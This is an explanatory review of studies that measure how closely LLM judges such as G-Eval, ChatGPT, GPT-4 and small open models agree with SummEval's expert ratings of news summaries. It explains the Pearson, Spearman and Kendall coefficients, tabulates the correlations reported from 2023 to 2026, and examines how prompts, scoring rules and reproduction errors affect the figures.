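# How well LLM judges agree with human raters on news summaries: the reported correlations and whether they hold up

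## How an LLM judge is compared with human raters

In automatic summarisation, a program shortens a document while keeping its main content. Judging the quality of a summary takes time and money, because someone has to read both the article and the summary. Since 2023 many researchers have instead used a large language model (LLM) to do the judging. An LLM is a program, such as ChatGPT or GPT-4, that writes text in response to instructions, and one used this way is called an LLM judge.

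Researchers usually test whether an LLM judge can stand in for people by having it rate summaries that people have already rated. They then compute a correlation coefficient, a number between -1 and 1 that expresses how closely the two sets of ratings move together. The best-known result, for a method called G-Eval, is an average coefficient of 0.514. Interpreting that figure requires knowing where the human ratings came from and what the coefficient measures.

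### From ratings to a coefficient

Several people score each summary for a quality such as coherence, and the researchers average their scores into one number per summary.

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, give the model a prompt with four parts: a description of the rating task, a definition of the quality with the criteria for rating it, the text to rate, and a closing request for the rating. Their coherence prompt, for example, introduces a summary of a news article and includes a scale of 1 to 5 and the same definition of coherence that the human raters had. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so Chiang and Lee collect 20 answers for each summary and average them. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, instead averages the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the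 probability that the model assigns to each as its next word. If the model puts 60% on 4 and 40% on 5, the score is 4.4.

The researchers now have two scores for every summary and can compute the correlation coefficient between them. They can compute it over all the summaries at once, article by article, or over the average scores of each summarisation system, and the choice affects the result.

The correlation coefficient treats the LLM judge's scores and the average human scores the same way, so a low value can mean that either the model or the people rated badly. Using it to test the model assumes that the human average is correct. For news summaries, the human ratings have come mostly from a single dataset.

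### SummEval

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues built the SummEval dataset to test the older automatic metrics, about three years before LLM judges became common. They described it in *SummEval* (2020), though later papers usually cite the 2021 journal version. They picked 100 articles at random from the test portion of CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news stories with short human-written highlights, and gathered the summaries that 16 systems had produced for each article, 1,600 in total.

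The systems date from 2017 to 2019. Some are extractive, copying sentences from the article, and others are abstractive, composing their own. The simplest is LEAD-3, a baseline that takes the first three sentences of the story. The most complex are T5, BART and Pegasus, neural networks trained first on large amounts of general text and then to summarise. These three are about three years older than ChatGPT.

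Raters scored each summary from 1 to 5, with 5 the best, on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. A coherent summary has a structure and builds up information about its topic across sentences, rather than just listing related facts. Consistency refers to agreement with the source article, not within the summary. A consistent summary contains only statements that the article entails, and raters were told to penalise invented ones. Fluency is judged on individual sentences and covers grammar, capitalisation, formatting and missing words. Relevance concerns the choice of content, so a summary loses marks for repeating itself or including unimportant material.

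A summary can score well on one of these four aspects and badly on another, as the summaries of one story in the dataset show. In the story, a guard at Buckingham Palace slipped on a manhole cover in front of tourists. One system's summary described this clearly, and the experts gave it 5.0 on every aspect. Another had confusing pronouns and factual errors, including the claim that the whole incident was "caught on a manhole cover". Its individual sentences read well enough, so it averaged 4.7 for fluency, but only 2.7 for coherence and 2.0 for consistency. A third had the facts right but repeated words ("camera camera camera"), so it scored 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency.

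Two panels rated all 1,600 summaries. Five crowdworkers scored each summary through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They needed at least 10,000 approved tasks, an approval rate of at least 97%, and a location in the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia. Fabbri and colleagues set the pay to average 12 dollars an hour. The other panel consisted of three experts. Two had written about summarisation for academic conferences, and the third had written an undergraduate thesis on it. "Expert" in this literature therefore means someone who has studied automatic summarisation rather than a news editor.

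Both panels received the same instructions. They saw the article beside a group of summaries in shuffled order, and each group included the human-written highlights as a common point of comparison. Only the experts had a second round, in which they reviewed scores that differed from a colleague's by more than two points and could see the others' first-round scores. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce), rose from 0.41 to 0.71. It is hard to say how much of that rise came from catching mistakes and how much from drifting towards the group. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledged the risk of drift and encouraged the experts to stay critical. They used only the expert ratings to test metrics, after finding almost no correlation between the two panels' averages.

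Later descriptions of the dataset do not always match. Chiang and Lee's appendix mistakenly says that three Mechanical Turk workers and two experts rated each summary. The data release by Fabbri and colleagues, *Summarization Repository* (2020), lists five workers and three experts, and Narayanan found the same numbers when she checked the individual records. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) reports 1,700 summaries from 17 models, and this claim has more support. Fabbri and colleagues mention 16 models but print human ratings for 17, two of them variants of Pegasus, and Narayanan found a copy of the data with 1,700 rows.

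### Three coefficients

Suppose there are n summaries, and write xᵢ for the human score of summary i and yᵢ for the judge's score. Pearson's r is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. Written out, with x̄ and ȳ for the averages:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

A summary adds to the numerator of this fraction when the human raters and the judge both score it above their own averages, or both below, and subtracts when one scores it above and the other below. The denominator keeps the result between -1 and 1. The correlation, r, measures how closely a plot of judge scores against human scores follows a straight line, and it equals 1 whenever the points lie exactly on a rising line. A judge whose scores are always exactly one point too high therefore has an r of 1, so a high correlation is not evidence that the scores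 themselves are right.

Spearman's rho is Pearson's r computed on ranks. One sorts the summaries by human score, sorts them again by judge score, and puts the positions into the formula above in place of the scores. If no two summaries tie, this simplifies to a form that MedCalc, a maker of statistical software, gives in its documentation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of summary i.

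Kendall's tau works on pairs. Take every possible pair of summaries, count the pairs that people and judge put in the same order (C, for concordant) and those they put in opposite orders (D, for discordant), and divide the difference by the total number of pairs:

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

This version also assumes no ties. Ratings on a five-point scale often tie, and researchers then need a variant of the formula.

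A small example makes the difference between rho and tau visible. Five summaries, ranked by people and by a judge:

| Summary | Human rank | Judge rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared rank differences add up to 4, so rho is 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24), or 0.8. The judge orders eight of the ten pairs as people do and reverses the other two (A and B, D and E), so tau is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6.

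The 0.8 and the 0.6 come from the same judge, so a reader who saw them in separate papers would be wrong to conclude that the first paper had the better judge. Tau is usually lower than rho on the same data. If human and judge scores together followed a normal distribution, an r of 0.5 would correspond to a rho of about 0.48 and a tau of about 0.33. Ratings on a scale of 1 to 5 do not follow that distribution very well, so these figures give only a rough idea of how far apart the coefficients tend to be.

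Pearson's r can also differ from both rank coefficients. Suppose people score five summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge scores them 4.0, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3 and 5.0. Both rank the summaries in the same order, so rho and tau are both 1. But r is only 0.88, because the judge's scores are unevenly spaced, with the first four 0.1 apart and the last 0.7 higher.

Researchers don't agree on which correlation coefficient to report. Chiang and Lee call the choice between Spearman and Pearson a long-standing question, see a trend towards Pearson since 2014, and report Pearson's r and Kendall's tau. For one ChatGPT set-up, they report an r of 0.45 and a tau of 0.36 on SummEval's coherence ratings. Part of the gap arises because they calculated r over all the summaries pooled together, but tau article by article.

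### What "moderate" means

Researchers commonly call a correlation of about 0.5 moderate, but that label comes from a table, and the tables disagree. Akoglu (2018), in *User's guide to correlation coefficients*, complains that researchers name the same strength of correlation differently, and asks authors to state the number itself.

The most influential scale for describing the strength of a correlation is the psychologist Jacob Cohen's. *Proposing Necessary but Not Sufficient Conditions Analysis* gives its thresholds as 0.10 for small, 0.30 for medium and 0.50 for large. Other papers use different scales. A table in *A mixed methods study assessing the adoption potential*, a study of a malaria test, classes 0.40 to 0.69 as moderate. *The climate comfort assessment for tourism purposes in Borobudur Temple Indonesia* classes 0.30 to 0.50 as low and 0.50 to 0.70 as moderate. A correlation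 of 0.45 is therefore medium on the first scale, moderate on the second and low on the third.

None of these boundaries is well justified. *Effect size guidelines for individual differences researchers* describes Cohen's as based on an essentially qualitative impression. Cohen also changed them over time, and in 1962 his threshold for a large correlation was 0.6. He advised using them only when no better frame of reference existed.

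Agreement between human experts is a more sensible yardstick for an LLM judge than Cohen's benchmarks for correlation size. Cohen had psychology in mind, where a researcher might correlate a personality trait with an outcome in life, and where correlations above 0.5 are rare. *Proposing Necessary but Not Sufficient Conditions Analysis* cites a collection of 708 such correlations with a median of 0.19. An LLM judge and a human rater are supposed to measure the same quality in the same summary, so their ratings should correlate much more strongly. According to Narayanan's figures, one expert's ratings correlate at 0.76 with the mean of the other two, averaged over SummEval's four aspects. That number somewhat overstates the experts' agreement, since they had seen one another's scores.

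Squaring Pearson's r gives the share of the variance in one set of scores that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. With an r of 0.5, the judge's scores account for 25% of the variance in human ratings. Predicting each human score from the judge's score would then give a typical error only about 13% smaller than guessing the human average every time, because the error shrinks with the square root of the unexplained share (√0.75 is about 0.87). The square of Spearman's rho is interpreted the same way, except that it refers to ranks.

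Kendall's tau is the easiest of the three to interpret. If tau is 0.42 and there are no ties, the judge orders 71 of every 100 pairs of summaries as people do and 29 the other way, because C and D must add up to 100 and differ by 42. Tossing a coin would match people on about 50. Each SummEval article has 16 summaries, which form 120 pairs, so such a judge would agree with people on about 85 pairs and disagree on about 35.

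Whether 71 in 100 is good enough depends on how the judge is used. A developer comparing two systems over hundreds of articles can tolerate many wrong pairs as long as the errors do not all favour one system. An editor who relies on the judge to choose between two summaries would be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

### Why researchers wanted to replace ROUGE

Before LLM judges, the main alternative to human raters was a reference-based metric, a formula that scores a summary by its similarity to one or more human-written summaries of the same article. The standard one is ROUGE (2004), which counts the words and word sequences that the two texts share. The later BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so a near-synonym can count as a partial match. These metrics are cheap to run, anyone can reproduce their scores, and they are still widely used. *References Matter*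 (Casola, Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found ROUGE in 79% of the summarisation papers it reviewed from recent language technology conferences, and BERTScore in 44%.

Scoring summaries against a reference assumes that better summaries resemble it more, but two people can summarise the same story well and share few words. Casola and colleagues scored SummEval's human-written references against one another, and they averaged 28.5 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest sequence of words in common. A system's score therefore depends on whose summary is used as the reference. When Casola and colleagues ranked systems by ROUGE with a single reference per article, then repeated the ranking with different but equally plausible references, the correlation between the two rankings was very weak to moderate.

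Many of the references in CNN/DailyMail are also poor summaries. They began as bullet points that were later strung together, and one in SummEval ends with an invitation to click for the latest Manchester United news. The experts gave the references an average of 3.26 for coherence, lower than they gave most of the systems, so a system could lose ROUGE points by writing a better summary than the reference.

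Fabbri and colleagues compared how the metrics and the experts ranked the systems. They averaged each system's scores over the articles and computed Kendall's tau between each metric's ranking and the experts'. ROUGE-1, which counts single words, reached 0.25 on coherence, 0.41 on relevance, 0.52 on fluency and 0.53 on consistency. ROUGE-L reached 0.07, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.15 on the same measures. The printed values fit 17 systems, which make 136 pairs. ROUGE-L's tau of 0.07 on coherence would then mean that it put 73 pairs in the experts' order and 63 in the reverse. All these figures were obtained with 11 references per article, whereas most datasets have one.

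ROUGE sometimes did better, and a version that counts matching three-word sequences reached a correlation of 0.71 on consistency. Fabbri and colleagues suspected that this was related to how heavily the systems copied from the articles. Copied sentences are usually true, and they share long sequences with references that draw on the same text. If so, the metric was measuring copying, and its agreement with the experts would weaken once systems began to write in their own words.

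Metrics that need no reference summary also did poorly. SUPERT and BLANC, both from 2020, compare the summary with the article itself, and they reached only 0.10 and 0.07 on coherence in the same test. Neither metric can use a definition of coherence, whereas an LLM judge's prompt can include the exact wording given to the human raters, which was a large part of its appeal. The ROUGE figures are low enough to be easy to beat, but they can't be compared directly with G-Eval's 0.514, because they are Kendall coefficients for whole systems and 0.514 is a Spearman coefficient for individual summaries.

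## The correlations reported between 2023 and 2026

Most published correlations between LLM judges and SummEval's experts are either summary-level or dataset-level. For a summary-level correlation, which some papers call sample-level, researchers compute one coefficient over the 16 summaries of each article and then average the 100 results. For a dataset-level correlation, they compute a single coefficient over all 1,600 summaries. The summary-level figure depends only on how well the judge separates better from worse summaries of the same story. The dataset-level figure also depends on whether a 4 means the same quality for one story as for another, so the two figures are not directly comparable, even for the same model.

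*AllSummedUp* (2025), a comparison of summarisation metrics, notes that researchers have not settled on one correlation coefficient. Most papers on LLM judges, however, follow G-Eval in reporting Spearman's rho for each of SummEval's four aspects, and many add the mean of the four.

### ChatGPT in early 2023

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first tests in *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (NLG is natural language generation, or text written by a program). They used ChatGPT's public website in February and March 2023 because OpenAI had not yet released a programming interface when they began, and they warn that this makes their results difficult to reproduce. They tried four prompts, two asking for a score from 0 to 100 and two for one to five stars. One prompt of each kind also included a human-written reference summary.

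The mean summary-level rho ranged from 0.402 to 0.425 across the four prompts, and the mean dataset-level rho from 0.368 to 0.385. Rho varied more between aspects than between prompts. At the summary level, it ranged from 0.420 to 0.474 for coherence and from 0.316 to 0.380 for fluency.

ROUGE did far worse on the same summaries. Its three common versions had mean summary-level rhos of 0.165 to 0.205, and BERTScore had 0.224. These figures can be compared with ChatGPT's, unlike the system-level ones that Fabbri and colleagues published. The early results attracted attention mainly because ChatGPT agreed with the experts about twice as strongly as ROUGE, the metric that most summarisation papers relied on. ChatGPT also needed no reference summary.

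The strongest older metric in the comparison was BARTScore. It uses BART, one of the networks whose summaries are in SummEval, and scores a summary by the probability that BART assigns to it given the article. A version with extra training on CNN/DailyMail reached a mean summary-level rho of 0.385, 0.04 below ChatGPT's best. At the dataset level, a version with further training on paraphrases reached a rho of 0.387, slightly above all four ChatGPT prompts, though three of those prompts scored higher on Pearson's r, by 0.02 at most. Wang and colleagues describe the dataset-level results as showing similar trends, which is true of ChatGPT's lead over ROUGE but not of its lead over BARTScore.

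A second team, Gao, Ruan and colleagues (2023), got higher correlations from ChatGPT in *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT*. They used a fixed version of the model, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, through the newly released API, and asked for all four ratings in one answer without defining the aspects. Rating all 1,600 summaries cost about $3.20, compared with an estimated $60 for a single human rater. The summary-level rho was 0.561 for coherence, 0.435 for consistency, 0.433 for relevance and 0.419 for fluency, averaging 0.462. The dataset-level correlations were almost the same, averaging 0.459.

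Most of the improvement over Wang's results is in coherence, where the best of Wang's four prompts reached 0.474. The cause is unclear because the two teams used different interfaces, prompt wording and numbers of aspects per answer, and possibly different versions of the model.

Wang's and Gao's teams also seem to have treated articles with tied ratings differently. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts gave all 16 summaries the same consistency rating on four of the 100 articles, and the same fluency rating on two. Rank correlation is undefined for those articles. Gao's team probably counted them as zero, while Wang's left them out. That would make Gao's figures 4% lower for consistency and 2% lower for fluency, which matches the reported BARTScore results. For consistency, Gao's figure is 0.367 and Wang's is 0.382. If Gao's team had left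 the undefined articles out, its mean for ChatGPT would be about 0.47.

Gao and colleagues also correlated each of the three experts' ratings with the panel's average. These summary-level correlations range from 0.61 to 0.89, and on every aspect the expert with the lowest correlation is well above ChatGPT. The comparison favours the experts because each expert's own ratings make up a third of the average, and because the experts had seen one another's scores before the second round.

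### GPT-4 and the figure of 0.514

The best-known result is from *G-Eval*, by Liu, Iter and colleagues at Microsoft (2023). They had GPT-4 rate SummEval summaries one aspect at a time, following evaluation steps it had generated, and averaged 20 answers per summary. The summary-level rho was 0.582 for coherence, 0.507 for consistency, 0.455 for fluency and 0.547 for relevance. They reported a mean rho of 0.514 and a mean Kendall's tau of 0.418.

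The printed means for GPT-4 do not quite match the aspect figures, which average 0.523 for rho and 0.423 for tau. In the GPT-3.5 row of the same table, the printed mean is 0.401, but the aspect figures average 0.409. The means for the older metrics are correct. Either the GPT means or some of the aspect figures must be wrong. The error is too small to affect any conclusion about GPT-4, but it is about a fifth of GPT-4's lead over its closest competitor.

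That competitor was UniEval, a metric built on T5, a language model far smaller than GPT-4. UniEval turns each aspect into a question about the summary and derives its score from the answer. Its mean rho was 0.474, so GPT-4's reported lead was 0.04. Liu and colleagues write that their method beat all previous ones "by a large margin", which is fair for the gap to ROUGE but generous for the gap to UniEval.

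Nearly all of GPT-4's lead over UniEval came from relevance, where it was ahead by 0.121, and consistency, where it was ahead by 0.061. On coherence and fluency it was ahead by less than 0.01, so a reader who cared only about those two had little reason to switch from UniEval.

Ignoring ties, the mean values of Kendall's tau imply that GPT-4 put about 85 of an article's 120 pairs of summaries in the same order as the experts, compared with about 83 for UniEval, 78 for BARTScore and 69 for ROUGE-1. The improvement from ROUGE to a trained neural metric was therefore much larger than the improvement from the best trained metric to GPT-4.

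GPT-4 still had a practical advantage, because nobody had to train it for the task. That may have contributed as much to the popularity of LLM judges as the extra 0.04 in correlation.

The choice of model affected the correlation more than the method did. With GPT-3.5 (the version called text-davinci-003) in place of GPT-4, G-Eval had a mean rho of 0.401, well below UniEval. GPTScore, an earlier metric that uses the probability a GPT model assigns to the summary instead of asking for a rating, reached 0.417. Liu's team could read GPT-3.5's probabilities directly, so they did not collect repeated answers from it as they did with GPT-4, and the two runs therefore differ slightly in more than the model.

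*Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*, published later in 2023, reported a less favourable result for GPT-4. It covers only the 12 abstractive systems in SummEval, or 1,200 summaries. The judge had to give a one-sentence reason and then a score. GPT-4's rho was 0.556 for consistency, 0.498 for fluency, 0.448 for relevance and 0.427 for coherence, an average of 0.482.

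These look like dataset-level figures, judging from the ROUGE scores in the same table. ROUGE-2, which counts shared two-word sequences, has a rho of 0.053 for fluency in that table. Wang's team used all 16 systems and found 0.062 at the dataset level and 0.159 at the summary level. The small difference between 0.053 and 0.062 probably comes from the four systems missing from the table's data.

GPT-4's 0.482 is therefore not evidence that the G-Eval result was too high. BARTScore is a fairer comparison because it was tested on the same 1,200 summaries. Its best version averages 0.413, about 0.07 below GPT-4. But GPT-4 trailed BARTScore on coherence, 0.427 to 0.455, even though coherence was GPT-4's best aspect under G-Eval. A single coefficient for one aspect is thus weak evidence of how well a model judges summaries in general. ChatGPT did worse than BARTScore overall, averaging 0.386 when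 it gave a reason first and 0.374 when it picked from five described options.

### Open models in 2025 and 2026

More recent figures come mainly from open models, which anyone can download and run. Most of them are small. The judges have between half a billion and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable values inside the network.

Deng, Kung and Peng (2025), in *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation*, wanted to know whether a model performs better when a separate component takes care of the format of its answer. As one of their tests they had three models rate all 1,600 summaries, and they computed summary-level correlations in the same way as G-Eval. Each model ran under six set-ups, ranging from a plain prompt to software that forces the answer into a template. The mean rho was 0.372 to 0.418 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.384 to 0.408 for Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.455 to 0.507 for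 Qwen3-8B. (The number after the model's name is its size in billions of parameters.)

The best Qwen3-8B result, a mean rho of 0.507 and a mean tau of 0.445, almost equals GPT-4's 0.502 and 0.446 in the G-Eval paper. These GPT-4 figures come from a run that used its ratings as whole numbers, without averaging. That run is the closest match because Deng's team also used whole-number ratings. Qwen3-8B was 0.07 lower than GPT-4 on coherence and about 0.06 higher on fluency. Even so, by 2025 a model small enough to run on a single graphics card could match the experts' ratings about as well as GPT-4 had two years earlier.

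*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested 16 open models with up to 14 billion parameters on the full dataset. The best was Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, with a rho of 0.619 for coherence, 0.555 for consistency, 0.482 for relevance and 0.423 for fluency. Its mean of 0.520 is just above the 0.514 of G-Eval, which used GPT-4, but this does not establish that Phi-4 is the better judge.

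The two numbers were calculated at different levels, though. Laddha and colleagues put all the ratings for an aspect into one list before correlating them, so their figure is dataset-level and should be compared with ChatGPT's 0.459 in Gao's study and GPT-4's 0.482 on the 12 abstractive systems. Phi-4's 0.520 is higher than both and is the highest mean dataset-level rho in any of these studies. A dataset-level figure for GPT-4 on all 1,600 summaries would show which of the two models correlates better with the human ratings, but nobody seems to have published one.

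Three models appear in both of the recent studies, and each has a lower correlation in *SLMJury*, which reports it at the dataset level, than in Deng's tests. Qwen3-8B has 0.453 in *SLMJury*, just below its range in Deng's tests. Llama-3.1-8B has 0.293 and Qwen2.5-7B has 0.324. The prompts also differ, so the lower correlations can't be attributed to the averaging level alone.

*SLMJury* also shows how agreement changes with model size, because it includes five models from the Qwen3 family. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, has a mean rho of 0.052, which is close to no agreement. The figure rises to 0.219 at 1.7 billion, 0.430 at 4 billion, 0.453 at 8 billion and 0.487 at 14 billion. Most of the gain comes by 4 billion parameters, and each larger model adds a few hundredths.

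A judge with a high rank correlation could still give scores far from the experts'. Phi-4 had a mean squared error of 1.258, or a typical gap of about 1.1 points on the five-point scale. Llama-3.1-8B had a smaller error of 0.954, despite its much lower rho of 0.293. Phi-4 is the better choice for ranking summaries, but neither model's score for a single summary is a good substitute for the experts' score.

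Guo's team reported the widest range of correlations. They ran G-Eval's four prompts on seven open models of up to 14 billion parameters, and summary-level rho ranged from -0.06 to 0.63 across the 28 combinations of model and aspect. The 0.63 is higher than GPT-4's result on any single aspect in the G-Eval paper, but it is the best of 28 results, so selection partly explains it. The team was studying a flaw in the scoring procedure and does not give means for the models.

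Two more studies from November 2026 use other measures. Narayanan reports Pearson's r for Qwen2.5 models, separately for the experts and the crowdworkers. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) gives Krippendorff's alpha between the experts and two newer open models, Gemma-3 and Qwen-3.5. Alpha was 0.516 for Gemma-3 and 0.557 for Qwen-3.5 on coherence, and 0.472 and 0.509 on relevance. It was negative for both models on fluency (-0.379 and -0.192).

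Those values aren't directly comparable with rho. Alpha falls when a judge is consistently harsher or more lenient than the experts, even if it ranks the summaries in the same order, whereas rho is unaffected by such a shift. The models may therefore have a negative alpha for fluency because they gave much lower marks than the experts, who mostly gave high ones, rather than because they ranked the summaries in reverse order.

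### The missing frontier models

Searches of recent preprints found no SummEval correlation for any of the most capable models of 2026, though one may exist in a company document or blog post. The gap is partly deliberate, as Laddha's team left out proprietary models because of their cost and because their results are hard to reproduce.

Other recent work on SummEval also relies on older or smaller judges. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a study of judges working in groups, uses GPT-4o-mini and three sizes of Gemma 3 on 700 of the dataset's summaries. Guo's team used stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but only to label other models' answers in a separate experiment.

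*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compares five newer LLM judges, from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi families, with crowdworkers who ranked six summaries of each text. The summaries and raters differ from SummEval's, so the paper's results would not extend the series that began in 2023.

The most striking recent figure comes from *ChartDiff* (2026), which is not about news. GPT-5.4 rated 300 short texts describing the differences between two charts, and its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 with human ratings. The difference between 0.5 and 0.91 is not good evidence of progress since GPT-4, because it is probably easier to agree on whether a text describes two charts correctly than on whether a news summary is coherent. The 300 texts also came from several models, and a correlation tends to be higher when the quality of the texts varies widely.

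### The typical range and whether it has risen

For ChatGPT, GPT-4 and open models with at least 7 billion parameters, the mean summary-level rho has usually been between 0.4 and 0.5. The lowest was 0.37, with an unfavourable prompt, and the highest was 0.514. Dataset-level means vary more, from 0.29 to 0.52, and the better judges score above 0.45.

The highest summary-level correlation is still the 0.514 that GPT-4 reached in 2023. The best figure from 2025 is 0.507. At the dataset level, the highest correlation went from 0.482 to 0.520, but the first figure covers 12 systems and the second 16, so the increase may not be real. The size of model needed to reach about 0.5 has changed more clearly.

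The flat record mostly shows that small models have caught up with GPT-4. Every judge with a mean rho from 2025 or 2026 has 14 billion parameters or fewer. Many much larger and more capable models have appeared since GPT-4, and the record doesn't show how well the best current ones would do. It therefore doesn't establish that the judges have reached a limit set by the human ratings, although the slowing gains in the Qwen3 family would fit that explanation.

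Each figure in the table is a mean over the four aspects. A range shows how that mean varied across the prompts or output formats in a study. The means for Gao's study and the study with 1,200 summaries are averages of the published figures for each aspect.

| Study | Judge or metric | Summaries | Summary-level rho | Summary-level tau | Dataset-level rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | ROUGE-1 | 1,600 | 0.192 | 0.150 | 0.176 |
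| Wang and colleagues | BERTScore | 1,600 | 0.224 | 0.175 | 0.237 |
| Wang and colleagues | BARTScore, trained on CNN/DailyMail | 1,600 | 0.385 | 0.305 | 0.355 |
| Liu and colleagues | UniEval | 1,600 | 0.474 | 0.377 | – |
| Wang and colleagues | ChatGPT (website) | 1,600 | 0.402–0.425 | 0.348–0.378 | 0.368–0.385 |
| Gao and colleagues | ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301) | 1,600 | 0.462 | – | 0.459 |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 1,600 | 0.401 | 0.320 | – |
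| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4 | 1,600 | 0.514 | 0.418 | – |
| *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* | ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301) | 1,200 | – | – | 0.374–0.386 |
| *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* | GPT-4 (gpt-4-0314) | 1,200 | – | – | 0.482 |
| Deng and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,600 | 0.372–0.418 | 0.322–0.363 | – |
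| Deng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 1,600 | 0.384–0.408 | 0.338–0.358 | – |
| Deng and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 1,600 | 0.455–0.507 | 0.399–0.445 | – |
| Laddha and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,600 | – | – | 0.293 |
| Laddha and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 1,600 | – | – | 0.324 |
| Laddha and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 1,600 | – | – | 0.453 |
| Laddha and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 1,600 | – | – | 0.487 |
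| Laddha and colleagues | Phi-4 (14B) | 1,600 | – | – | 0.520 |

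## How the prompt and the scoring rule change the result

Two teams can give the same model the same summaries and report different correlations, because each team chooses its own prompt and its own rule for turning the model's answers into a score. G-Eval's 0.514 came from a particular prompt and scoring rule. When later studies changed these, the correlation often changed by more than GPT-4's lead over its closest competitor.

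### The G-Eval method

Liu and colleagues use a separate prompt for each aspect. Each prompt, like Chiang and Lee's, starts by describing the task and defining the aspect, with its rating scale.

The model writes the third part, a list of evaluation steps. The researchers give it the task description and the definition, add the line "Evaluation Steps:", and let it continue. For coherence, it wrote three steps: read the article and identify the main topic and key points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues call this automatic chain-of-thought, after the practice of having a model reason before it answers. The name is a little misleading, because the steps are general instructions and don't reason about any particular summary. The second step also strays from the definition of coherence, since covering the key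 points is part of relevance in SummEval.

The article and the summary follow, and the prompt ends with a form with the aspect's name, a blank, and an instruction to give scores only.

The model could simply fill in the blank, but Liu and colleagues saw two problems with using that number. One digit, often 3, tends to dominate the answers, and models usually give whole numbers even when told to use decimals, so many summaries end up tied. They therefore use a probability-weighted average, as Narayanan does:

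score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

Here sᵢ is one of the possible scores and p(sᵢ) is its probability. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so the researchers estimated them from 20 answers to the same prompt. Suppose two of the answers give a score of 1, seven give 2, eight give 3 and three give 4. The estimated probabilities are 0.10, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.15, and the final score is 0.10 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.40 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 = 2.6, the same as the plain average of the 20 answers. Taking the most common answer instead would give 3.

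In an example in the G-Eval paper, G-Eval gives a summary a coherence score of 2.59. The summary wrongly says that Paul Merson came on as a late substitute in a football match, when the article is about his row with the player who did. Gao and colleagues print a summary with the same opening, which the three experts scored 2, 1 and 1 for coherence. If it is the same summary, G-Eval's score was more than a point above the experts' average, though that alone need not lower the correlation.

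Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Without the evaluation steps, GPT-4's rho fell by 0.009 to 0.023, depending on the aspect. Using whole-number ratings instead of weighted ones lowered it by 0.001 to 0.036. A bare prompt that only asked for a score from 1 to 5, with no task description, definition or steps, lowered it by 0.059 to 0.086. Most of the long prompt's benefit therefore came from the task description and the aspect's definition, with rather little from the evaluation steps, which were the new part of the method.

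*Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (2023) reports that its method, AutoCalibrate, improved GPT-4's correlation on SummEval by 7.3%. The baseline was a prompt without scoring criteria, so some of the gain may come from having criteria at all.

### Attempts to reproduce the figures

Chiang and Lee tried to reproduce G-Eval's published correlations from the code and GPT-4 answers that Liu's team had released. They only had to calculate the correlations, but they could not get the same numbers.

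Their recalculated values of Kendall's tau were 0.463 for coherence (0.457 in the preprint), 0.419 for consistency (0.425), 0.409 for relevance (0.433) and 0.457 for fluency (0.378). The discrepancy on fluency is far too large to be explained by rounding, and it means that G-Eval's released answers agreed with the experts better on fluency than the preprint reported.

The final version of the G-Eval paper, from December 2023, has new fluency figures. GPT-4's tau on fluency is now 0.455, very close to Chiang and Lee's value, and its rho has risen from 0.455 to 0.506. But Liu and colleagues left the mean rho at 0.514, although the four aspects in the final table average 0.536. The best-known figure in this literature is therefore about 0.02 too low by the paper's own results.

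The correction changes some comparisons with other judges. GPT-4's lead over UniEval on fluency grows from 0.006 to 0.057, and its mean lead grows from the reported 0.04 to about 0.06. With whole-number ratings, GPT-4 averages 0.519 rather than 0.502, which puts it slightly ahead of the 0.507 that Deng's team got from Qwen3-8B in 2025.

The fluency result has two further problems. Chiang and Lee found that the released prompt had GPT-4 rate fluency from 1 to 3, while the human raters had used 1 to 5, and that its criteria also differed considerably from theirs. A three-point scale gives the model fewer scores to distinguish summaries, and with different criteria it may be rating a different quality. In Chiang and Lee's own tests, the mismatch significantly lowered ChatGPT's correlation with human ratings when it had to analyse the summary before rating it.

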